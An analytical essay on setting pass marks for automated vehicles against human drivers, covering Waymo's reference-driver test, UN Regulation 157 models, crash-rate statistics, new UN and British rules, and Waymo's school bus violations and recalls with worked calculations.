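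The European regulation has a similar gap. Its example table of things a car may encounter includes animals, debris and shopping carts, but the only vehicle signals it lists are turn indicators. The regulation also tells manufacturers to consider human factors and miscommunication, but gives no values for them. The model by Zhou and colleagues reduces everything people do to speeding up, slowing down and changing lanes, and treats a pedestrian crossing the road as a kind of lane change. These simplifications make the calculations possible, but they leave out the gestures and glances people use to settle who goes first.

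Testers draw scenarios from recordings, most of which lack the habits that people may develop around driverless cars. Requirements about social behaviour don't push testers to fill this gap either. Op den Camp and de Gelder classify duties such as not confusing other road users as "soft" requirements, for which regulations provide no strict measure. Instead, the manufacturer describes how its system responds and the authority checks the evidence.

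A tester can estimate how often unlisted kinds of encounter occur with a rule that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If 10,000 recorded encounters include 20 kinds that appear only once, about one encounter in 500 will be of an unlisted kind. In the invented example, that means two such encounters per million km, the same rate as for red-light runners. If the car failed in one in 100 of these encounters, they would add 0.02 failures per million km, nearly seven times as many as all the listed kinds combined.

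Even this estimate misses differences between situations that look the same in the database, such as the wave and the distracted driver. To find these, someone has to watch video of local junctions and ask people who know the junctions, such as bus drivers, traffic police and cyclists, when they go out of turn and how they signal it. The tester can then add tags for gestures and order of arrival, and count how often each occurs. Where no count exists yet, reporting the risk for a range of plausible exposures would be better than leaving the scenario out, which has the same effect on the sum as assuming it never happens.

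## Setting the pass mark against a human driver

Suppose testing shows that an automated car will have one injury crash per million miles. Regulators and developers usually compare the car with a human driver to decide whether it is safe enough to approve, so the verdict depends on which human they choose.

### Which human driver

The average driver is the easiest standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose such drivers do 10 percent of the driving and cause 40 of every 100 crashes. Everyone else causes the other 60, and would cause about 67 if they did all the driving. An automated car that has 80 crashes over the same total distance beats the average by 20 percent, but it crashes about 20 percent more often than people who are sober, rested and watching the road.

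An attentive, unimpaired driver is a stricter standard. It also suits simulation, because a tester can put a model of that driver in the same scenario as the car. The comparison measures how quickly and how well the car reacts. But if the model starts from the car's position and speed, the comparison doesn't account for any mistake the car had already made, such as approaching too fast.

A legal ideal can cover those earlier decisions. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that British law judges human drivers against a "careful and competent" one. Such a driver would presumably slow down near a school before any child appeared. But this standard is hard to derive from driving data. On free-flowing 30 mph roads, 43 percent of British drivers speed, so records of what people do there don't show what the ideal driver would do.

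Comparing a self-driving car's crash rate with the rate for all human drivers measures outcomes, so anything the car does to prevent a crash counts in its favor, including slowing down early. The comparison becomes precise only after many millions of miles, when the cars are already on the road. It also leaves out cases where a car blocks a junction without hitting anything.

The Law Commissions, which review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, considered three standards for automated vehicles. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, lists them as a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but on little else. The fault-based standard seems the worst of the three for mixed traffic, because a car could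 meet it without ever avoiding a crash caused by someone else's mistake.

### Waymo's attentive driver

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed public account of a test that compares an automated car with an attentive driver. Waymo runs this test before it starts a driverless service in a new area. The test covers only the "responder role", in which somebody else does something surprising and the car has to react.

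Engineers begin by listing combinations of road users, movements, road features and traffic signals. They drop those outside the operational design domain and those that could not lead to a conflict, then check the list against crash databases and recordings of ordinary driving. For San Francisco and central Phoenix, they started with scenarios from Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, and looked for differences in the traffic. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler, so the engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the car's path. They also added pedestrians who appear from behind double-parked vehicles.

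The reference driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no such driver exists, because everyone looks away from the road sometimes. They fitted its response time to recordings of people who were looking at the road when a conflict began.

Measuring those response times was harder than it sounds. In a laboratory, the clock starts when a light comes on, but a car that drifts out of its lane gives no such signal. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, based their method on surprise. As *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains it, the clock starts when the first evidence appears that contradicts what the driver expected, and the driver responds once enough of it has accumulated. In Waymo's version this becomes a straight line:

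response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event to when the evidence is complete. With an invented intercept of 0.5 seconds and a slope of 0.6, the driver responds in 0.68 seconds to a child who suddenly appears over 0.3 seconds, and in 1.7 seconds to a car that drifts across over 2 seconds. Lowering the intercept makes the driver faster in every scenario, which is roughly like choosing a quicker person from the population. Waymo uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles, because collisions with pedestrians and cyclists are more likely to cause severe injury.

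Once the reference driver has responded, it can brake, swerve left or swerve right. Waymo simulates all three and keeps the best result, which makes the standard tougher because a person would have to pick one without knowing how the others would end. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the reference driver in the responder role prevented 84 percent of the serious injury risk.

Waymo then runs its own software through the same scenarios in simulation, mostly with sensor data it recorded on a test track. It repeats about 70 of them on the track with soft mannequins, and accepts the simulator only if the simulated runs produce at least as many collisions as the track runs. It also runs slower and faster versions of the reference driver. If these fail about equally often in a group of scenarios, that group can't be used to tell good driving from bad, so the engineers add more scenarios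 to it.

To pass, the car must have no more collisions and no more likely serious injuries than the reference driver. This must hold in each group of related scenarios, and also for all vehicles combined and for all pedestrians and cyclists combined. A collision counts as a likely serious injury if the estimated probability of serious injury is at least 5 percent for a collision between vehicles, 10 percent for an adult pedestrian or a cyclist, and 1.5 percent for a child on foot.

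For San Francisco and Phoenix, the evaluation contained more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and the car met the criteria. Waymo also reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over on the road. About a quarter of these (106) were of a kind that the scenario list had not covered, which is a large share for a list that engineers had compiled systematically. Waymo added them to the list.

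The result deserves some weight because the reference driver sets a demanding standard and the separate groups prevent good performance around lorries from making up for poor performance around cyclists. But Waymo designed and ran the test and reported the result, without publishing the intercepts or the collision counts behind the pass. Good and bad results can also cancel out within a group. If the reference driver collides in 40 scenarios, a car can avoid 12 of those collisions, collide in 10 scenarios that the reference driver handled, and pass with 38 collisions.

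The collision count leaves out impacts to the rear of the car and any collision while the car is stationary. The test also doesn't estimate whether hard braking would cause a crash among the vehicles behind. These omissions matter among people who expect a car to roll through or squeeze past, since a stop may surprise them.

An example in the paper also suggests that the reference driver's results depend on how the car itself approaches a hazard. In one group of scenarios with crossing pedestrians, a new software version slowed down early where the old one had passed close by. The reference driver's results changed too, because the car's new behaviour affected when the reference driver began to react. If a car approached too fast, the reference driver it has to beat would presumably start with the same disadvantage.

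A test of the responder role does not cover harm that begins without anyone else doing something surprising. *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) recalls a cat that sat under a stationary Waymo for several seconds before the car pulled away and killed it. A woman was crouching beside the car, trying to coax the cat out, and critics said a human driver would have noticed that something was wrong. The test also does not cover cases where the car itself breaks a rule, such as the illegal passes of stopped school buses reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

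### The drivers in UN Regulation 157

United Nations Regulation 157, from 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver, which help decide whether a human could have prevented a given collision. They apply when another car cuts in, when the car ahead moves away to reveal a slower one, or when the car ahead brakes.

In one model, the driver reacts after a fixed delay. When a car in the next lane moves more than 0.375 metres from the middle of that lane, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds, and takes a further 0.6 seconds to reach the full deceleration of 7.6 m/s². The other model uses fuzzy logic to grade a threat on a scale instead of applying a single cut-off, so the driver brakes gently for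 a mild threat and harder for a serious one.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman checked both models against people in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (2024). They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. In each, a car had cut in and the driver behind had braked in time. They removed the driver's braking and let each model take over. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

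| | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the human driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly, which put it further over the line by the time the model braked. If a car 1.8 metres wide is driving in a lane 3.5 metres wide, its side is 0.475 metres from the lane marking when the model's 1.15-second delay before braking begins. At a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second, the car is 0.1 metres over the line when the delay ends. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres over. People react faster when a situation is more urgent, but the model's delay stays the same. The fuzzy model has the opposite fault of reacting to small sideways movements that most drivers would ignore, and it once braked for a car that was still two lanes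 away.

The sample somewhat favours the human drivers, because every event in it ended without a crash. But only 3 of the 685 events the researchers drew it from were crashes, so leaving them out can't have changed much. The drivers were probably not especially careful, since all of them had to brake or swerve suddenly and two-thirds were under 35. A model of a careful driver therefore shouldn't react later than they did.

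An automated car could therefore pass against the fixed-delay model and fail against the fuzzy one in the same event. If the model reacts too slowly, a car can pass despite collisions that people would have avoided, and if it is oversensitive, a car may have to do more than any person could. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) reports that results also depend on the values chosen for the scenarios, and that the size of this effect varies with the driver model and the test criterion.

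Waymo's reference driver handles urgency better, because a more sudden event has a shorter ramp-up time and so produces a faster response. But the numbers in Regulation 157 are public, which allowed outsiders to find the fault in the fixed-delay model. Nobody outside Waymo can check its reference driver the same way without the intercepts.

### Comparing crash rates

Comparisons with the driving population avoid the need to model a driver. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), an early comparison published by Waymo, lists every collision and minor contact, along with those that a simulation predicted would have happened if the test driver had not taken over. Two kinds of crash that are common in national statistics, leaving the road and hitting a fixed object, were absent, but crashes that other drivers had helped to cause remained.

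*Automated vehicles* cites later peer-reviewed research by Waymo, which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025 and finds 85 percent fewer serious injury crashes than for human drivers. The company also claims 92 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, and 82 percent fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims.

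These differences are large, but serious crashes are rare, so the exact percentages are less certain than they look. Suppose human drivers would have had 13 serious crashes over some distance and the fleet had 2, a reduction of 85 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for a count of 2 runs from about 0.2 to 7.2, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 44 to 98 percent. With ten times as many crashes on both sides, the interval would narrow to between 76 and 91 percent. We can learn very little about deaths from 56.7 million miles, because at the American average of roughly one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have a 57 percent chance of covering that distance without one.

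The comparison also depends on choosing the right human drivers. If people on the fleet's own streets crash half as often as the benchmark assumes, a true reduction of 70 percent will look like 85 percent. The British government gives problems like this as a reason for not setting a numerical target. It says that safety varies with the type of road, local data are often too sparse, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. It also notes that the favourable results come from a single operator. The insurance study used data that Waymo provided, so it is only partly independent.

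*Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes scoring a car's driving against a list of behaviours drawn from European approval rules and the British Highway Code. It rejects national collision statistics as a basis for the approval target. It also argues that nobody has a solid plan for monitoring whether approved cars obey road rules. The scoring method still needs testing, but the point about monitoring is fair, because a fleet can have a very low crash rate while breaking a rule every day.

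### The United Nations rules of 2026

The forum that approved the new rules in June 2026 is part of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but its members include countries outside Europe, such as Japan and Australia. It approved two texts because countries approve cars in different ways. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and it takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into national law. Draft Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve a vehicle type before sale and recognise each other's approvals.

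Regulation 185 is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, when the six-month objection period in the United Nations notice ends. UN News had reported in June that the rules were expected to take effect within about a month. If the regulation passes, it will still not apply in a country that has objected or has given notice that it will not apply it from the date it takes effect.

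According to *Automated vehicles*, a vehicle under the regulation should, as a "general concept", be no less safe than a competent and careful human driver. This standard resembles the one in Regulation 157, but the new text doesn't rely on a fixed driver model. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) describes manufacturers' main duties under the global text. They must test their vehicles, run a safety management system, and set out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle can safely perform the whole driving task. They must also monitor and report on the vehicles after sale. According to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative said that the rules rely on these duties more than on strict pass/fail criteria.

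An authority also judges the manufacturer's evidence on compliance with traffic rules and with the ban on unreasonable disruption. There is no numerical test, for example, for whether a car waits too long at a junction.

Much therefore depends on the guidance about the competent and careful driver. A proposal in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to define this driver, provided they explain the choice and allow for national differences. They could use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or both, and the guidance would not presume that any one approach is better. The working party on automated vehicles was due to receive a revised draft in September 2026.

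The problems with Regulation 157's models are a good reason for this flexibility. A rule that prescribed the fixed-delay model would have made the standard a driver who reacts half a second too late. A reference driver is also of little use for judging whether a car leaves enough room for a cyclist or gives way politely, but a list of behaviours can cover both.

But a manufacturer that may choose its own standard has an incentive to choose one that its car meets. Two cars could both be approved as equal to a competent and careful driver without anyone comparing them with the same driver. Authorities could reduce this problem without prescribing a method, by requiring every manufacturer to publish the response times and approach speeds of the driver it used as its standard and to run a small common set of scenarios. Some countries may go further on their own. China's representative welcomed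 the texts but said more work was needed and that China's national rules would add more detailed provisions.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer with the vehicles than without them.

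The statement doesn't yet have legal force. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September (CMS, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027, subject to the consultation's outcome.

The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level that the act allows. When the previous government proposed this standard, 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it. Some respondents to a later call for evidence found it unambitious, while industry respondents said that nobody had defined a higher standard that a tester could measure. One respondent worried that very cautious vehicles would make the people around them drive more aggressively.

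The draft's ten principles on behaviour say that vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, behave predictably, and be considerate around children and others at particular risk. The government argues that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will together be as safe as those drivers. This is plausible, but an automated car can signal correctly, keep its distance and still misread a plastic bag as a rock, a type of mistake human drivers rarely make. The separate duty to monitor the fleet's performance every year is therefore an important check.

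The tenth principle says that comparisons with human drivers and "data derived from human drivers" should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules, in comparable places and circumstances. This makes sense for the reference driver, with whom the car is compared, because a tester shouldn't excuse an automated car for speeding just because 43 percent of people do it. Read literally, however, the principle might also cover the data used to simulate traffic. A developer who removed every rule-breaker from that traffic would be testing the car in unrealistic conditions. The final text should say that the restriction applies only to the reference driver.

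### A child outside a school in Santa Monica

A collision on 23 January 2026 shows how much the choice of comparison matters. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at a primary school at about 8:30 am when it turned into a street where five cars were queuing in the opposite direction. A nine-year-old got out of the last car in the queue and crossed quickly in front of that car, behind a large SUV. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries.

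Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. It adds that the company's peer-reviewed model shows a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the difference matters, because a car has less than a fifth as much energy at 6 mph as at 14 mph.

The comparison assumes that the human driver would also have been travelling at 17 mph. For a car that brakes steadily:

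impact speed² = approach speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

For Waymo's model driver, the last term is 17² − 14² = 93, in mph squared. With the same braking distance, that driver would have stopped just before reaching the child if they had approached at √93, or about 9.6 mph. For the Waymo, the term is at least 17² − 6² = 253, so the car would have stopped in time from about 15.9 mph.

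| | Approach speed | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car | 17 mph | under 6 mph |
| Attentive driver, according to Waymo | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| The same driver, approaching more slowly | 9.6 mph | 0 |
| Waymo's car, approaching more slowly | 15.9 mph | 0 |

So the company's comparison tests how fast the car reacted, but not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed beside a queue of cars outside a school. If both drivers brake at 7.6 m/s², the car would have to start braking about 0.28 seconds sooner than the reference driver to hit the child at 6 mph instead of 14. The result also depends on the model's response time, since a reference driver who reacted 0.2 seconds faster would have hit the child at about 9 mph.

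These simplified calculations assume constant braking, treat the company's rounded speeds as exact and put the child in the same place each time. She had nearly crossed the car's path when its front right corner hit her, so a slower car might have missed her. The figure of 9.6 mph is also lower than necessary, because a slower driver travels less far while reacting. If the model driver needs one second to react, an approach at about 14 mph would have been slow enough.

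The car's speed would not necessarily fail a purely legal standard either. The limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. On the figures above, the car would have stopped in time at 15 mph. An attentive human driving at 25 mph, with the same one-second reaction, would have hit the child before starting to brake. Whether the Waymo did better than a careful driver therefore depends on how fast careful drivers pass that queue at drop-off time, which a tester could measure from the roadside.

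NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a probable cause. In the meantime, developers could run each comparison twice, once with the reference driver starting at the automated car's speed and once at the speed that careful people choose on that street. If the car outperforms the reference driver only in the first comparison, it reacts well but approaches too fast.

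## Checking test results against the road: robotaxis and school buses

A passed test is a prediction about how a system will behave in traffic, and an operator can check it only by recording what its cars do there. Waymo's trouble with school buses is a useful case because the rule is unusually clear. All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Identifying a violation doesn't require defining "reasonable care." Cameras on the buses also record many violations, so the evidence doesn't come only from the company.

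### From one incident in Atlanta to a recall query

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and passed the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a news report and opened an inquiry on 17 October. It had only one incident on file, but considered similar earlier incidents very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

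On 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, sent Waymo a letter citing 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. Claims Journal (2025) reports that five of them happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software, and that in one case a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and says the company refused. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025).

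Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars that were waiting for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on to clear the path. In the terms of the rulebooks described earlier, making way now ranked above staying stopped. Waymo installed an update to correct this between 5 and 17 November.

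Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault that the recall addressed, but Austin's school district alone had counted 20 by 1 December, so at least eight had no established link to it. The five November violations in the district's letter are also hard to classify because the update took 12 days to reach every car. A violation on 10 November could have involved either the old software or the new.

The violations continued after the update. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* puts the Austin total at 22 or more after an incident on 19 December, with children visible in seven of the videos. Blad reports 23 in Austin by late January 2026 and nine in Atlanta since May 2025. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least two dozen in Austin by 23 January, the day the NTSB opened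 its own investigation. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another violation in Austin on 25 March.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the fault. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to the Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified in its first inquiry happened after the update was complete. Austin's published counts up to January show only four or five incidents after the district's letter, so NHTSA must know of many that those counts don't include. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the opening document, reports that NHTSA treats its total number of incidents as confidential.

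The fix could have reduced the rate of violations even though most came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 20 violations in the 13 school weeks before the fix and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it. Then 60 percent came after the fix, although the weekly rate fell by 44 percent. If the fleet also met twice as many buses each week, the rate per encounter fell by 72 percent. NHTSA's statement that most violations came after the fix does show that they didn't stop, which is enough reason to ask what caused the later ones.

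### The car that stopped and asked

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of the later violations, which is unusually well documented. At about 7:55 am on 12 January, a westbound bus stopped for students on a five-lane street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty eastbound Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the eastbound lane beside the Waymo. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo.

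Perception was at least part of the problem. Even in daylight and clear weather, the car needed help determining whether the signals were active. Waymo had been collecting data on light patterns with the school district, which suggests that its software had trouble recognising some of them. A tester can catch this with an ordinary scenario test, by showing the car buses with different lights, at different distances and angles, and counting how often it fails to recognise an active signal.

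A missing rule seems a less likely cause, because the car first stopped and requested the information that determines whether it must wait. In the autumn fault, by contrast, cars stopped for a bus but then prioritized getting out of its way. A scenario test could have caught that fault too, but only if it ran until the bus retracted its arm, since the cars would have passed a test that ended when they stopped.

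The remote worker's wrong answer appears to have been the immediate cause on 12 January, although the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or explained what the worker could see. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo's safety chief told a Senate hearing that the company uses remote operators when a car meets a situation it can't handle on its own. Their mistakes are therefore part of the system's error rate, but testing the driving software alone would not reveal them, nor would a simulation in which the remote worker is always right. A tester would have to show real remote workers a mix of buses with active and inactive signals, under realistic time pressure, and count their mistakes.

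The tester should also check what the car does with an answer that contradicts its own sensors. Suppose the car's cameras give a 90 percent chance that the signals are active, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 99 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 8.3 percent

So even when a very reliable worker says "No", there is about a one in 12 chance that the car is about to drive past children. If a second worker independently says "No" as well, the chance falls to 0.1 percent. It would fall by less if both were looking at the same unclear video. Waiting until the bus moves off delays the car only briefly, so it seems reasonable to require more than one "No" before a stopped car can go.

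The other drivers may also have contributed. Four had passed the bus before the worker answered, and a worker who sees traffic passing a bus may assume that its signals are off. The NTSB has published no evidence on this. A tester could check by showing workers the same bus twice, once with the surrounding cars waiting and once with them driving past. If the answers differ, other drivers' violations are making the system worse. The Waymo may also have influenced the driver behind it, who had waited until the Waymo moved. A count of Waymo's violations leaves out any violations its cars prompt in other drivers.

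### Comparing the cars with Austin's drivers

In response to the NTSB's announcement, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that none of the events had involved a collision, that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the United States, and that they perform better around buses than human drivers do. He also praised Austin's school district for reducing violations by human drivers "from 10,000+ a year". In November 2026 the company said it had received no citations since March.

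Twenty-five violations without a collision are very little evidence of safety, because they are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a collision in as many as 11 percent of violations. Violations by human drivers also almost always end harmlessly. School Bus Fleet cites a survey estimate of 39.3 million illegal passes a year in the United States. If even one in 1,000 ended with a car hitting a child, there would be about 39,000 such collisions a year, too many to go unnoticed.

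The comparison with 10,000 human violations needs two denominators that Waymo's statement doesn't provide: how often Austin's human drivers meet a stopped bus, and how often Waymo's cars do. Suppose human drivers there meet one 3.6 million times a year and pass it illegally 10,000 times, which is once in 360 encounters. At the district's figure of 1.5 violations a week, the verdict on Waymo depends on the size of its own exposure:

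| Stopped buses that Waymo's cars meet in Austin each week | Waymo's violation rate | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 133 | 2.7 times as high |
| 540 | 1 in 360 | the same |
| 2,000 | 1 in 1,333 | about a quarter as high |

"Thousands" of encounters a week across the country is compatible with every row, because no number is given for Austin. The district has also reduced violations from the 10,000 figure. If human drivers now commit half as many, Waymo's cars would have to encounter 1,080 buses a week, not 540, to do as well as they do.

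Both counts should include only encounters in which the driver could have broken the rule. A car stuck behind another that has already stopped can't pass the bus, and drivers don't have to stop for a bus with its signals off. The comparison should also match encounters by type of road and time of day, since drivers may be more likely to pass a bus across five lanes than on a narrow street. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December 2025, NHTSA requested most of the data this requires: the number of stopped school buses that each Waymo had encountered, where each car had operated, and which software version was running in each incident.

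Even a favourable comparison with human drivers wouldn't show that Waymo had met its legal duty, because the duty to wait applies to each bus, regardless of how many earlier ones a driver waited for. In Myers and Saigol's scheme, described earlier, this would be a prescriptive rule, which a single breach is enough to fail. The human average also includes drivers who can be punished for breaking this law, so a car that matched it would break the law as often as human drivers do on average. A developer who finds a software fault can also remove it from every car at once, while no comparable remedy exists for careless human drivers.

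The best reply to this is that no system recognises every bus, and that keeping Waymo's cars off the road could make things worse. If they illegally pass fewer buses per encounter than human drivers do, the pause that Austin requested would have slightly increased violations, because some passengers would have travelled in other cars. That's a reasonable argument, but it depends on the missing encounter counts. Waymo's conduct also suggests that it didn't consider the comparison decisive. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around buses, and Waymo's safety board still decided on the recall after reviewing human violation rates. It seems sensible to treat every violation as a defect to be explained and corrected, and to use the rates to decide how urgently to restrict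 the service.

### Showing that a fix works

Engineers start testing a fix with the incidents that made it necessary. They turn each incident into a regression scenario, a test they repeat on every later version of the software to check that the fault hasn't returned. They should also run it on the version that had the fault. If that version passes, the scenario hasn't reproduced the fault, and a pass by the new version is no evidence that the fix works.

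The engineers then vary the scenario, because a fix can work for the recorded case and fail in similar ones. The Atlanta car approached from a side street, while the car on 12 January was facing the bus across a wide road. They could also change the light pattern, how long the bus waits, whether other cars pass it, and what the remote worker answers. The engineers have to look for new faults too. Waymo's update changed the balance between making way and staying put, so they should check that cars still move aside for an ambulance and don't wait indefinitely behind a parked school bus with its signals off.

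Regression scenarios show whether particular faults are gone, but estimating the new violation rate requires data from encounters on real streets. Suppose the cars used to break the rule in one of every 500 encounters. By the 3/n bound from the discussion of failure rates, the operator would need about 1,500 encounters without a violation to claim a lower rate with 95 percent confidence.

| Claim about the new rate | Encounters needed with no violation | Encounters needed with one violation |
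|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 500, the old rate | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 23,700 |

If the cars meet 750 stopped buses a week, an operator needs two weeks without a violation to show any improvement and 20 weeks to show a tenfold one. It should also allow for uncertainty about the old rate. The estimate of one in 500, based on 19 violations in 9,500 encounters, is compatible with a true rate as low as one in 830. The operator would therefore need about 2,500 encounters without a violation, rather than 1,500, before claiming any improvement.

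As with simulated runs, a new release that affects behaviour around buses normally restarts the count. The operator also has to decide in advance how long to count, because if it announces success as soon as it reaches a long enough clean run, it will eventually get one by luck.

The published Austin counts allow a rough check of Waymo's claim, repeated by The Independent, that the update brought "material improvement". Between the district's letter of 20 November and 23 January, the total number of violations rose by four or five. If schools were open for about six of those nine weeks, the earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about nine on average. At that rate, the chance of four or fewer would have been 5.5 percent, and of five or fewer 12 percent. The rate probably fell, but this evidence isn't conclusive, and the four or five new violations make a complete fix unlikely.

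Waymo's claim of no citations since March is potentially much stronger. If schools were open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and 9 November, the old rate would have produced 30 citations. A clean record over that time would put the upper limit on the new rate at 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old one. If the cameras and video reviewers catch only half of all violations, the limit for violations doubles to 0.3 a week. The claim also doesn't contradict NHTSA, which hasn't said when in the year after the update its incidents happened, so most of them could have come before April. Waymo could make its case far more convincing by publishing the number of stopped buses its cars met in each city and month, and every violation in its own logs, cited or not.

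### Closed lanes and dark signals

An operator that logs every encounter can also notice a new fault sooner. By Waymo's account, its monitoring picked up the first known case of the autumn fault on 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the update reached the last car on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. An automatic alarm might shorten this delay. If violations normally happen once in ten weeks, two or more in the same week would happen by chance only about once in 214 weeks, so a second violation within a week is a good reason to look for a shared cause.

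The operator also has to decide what the cars may do in the meantime. Waymo acted more cautiously on freeways than around Austin's schools. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall of 3,871 vehicles on 8 June, and began to resume freeway service on 25 June with new software.

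Regression scenarios based only on the April events would have tested whether cars noticed a closed ramp. A car could have passed them all and still driven between cones a month later. Waymo attributes the May failures partly to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. This resembles the autumn school bus fault, in which a sensible rule overrode a more important one. Testers should therefore look for the same mistake wherever a temporary instruction conflicts with an ordinary driving goal. The June update also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only where a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. That condition would not obviously cover the traffic break of November 2026, in which a Waymo tried to get past police cars.

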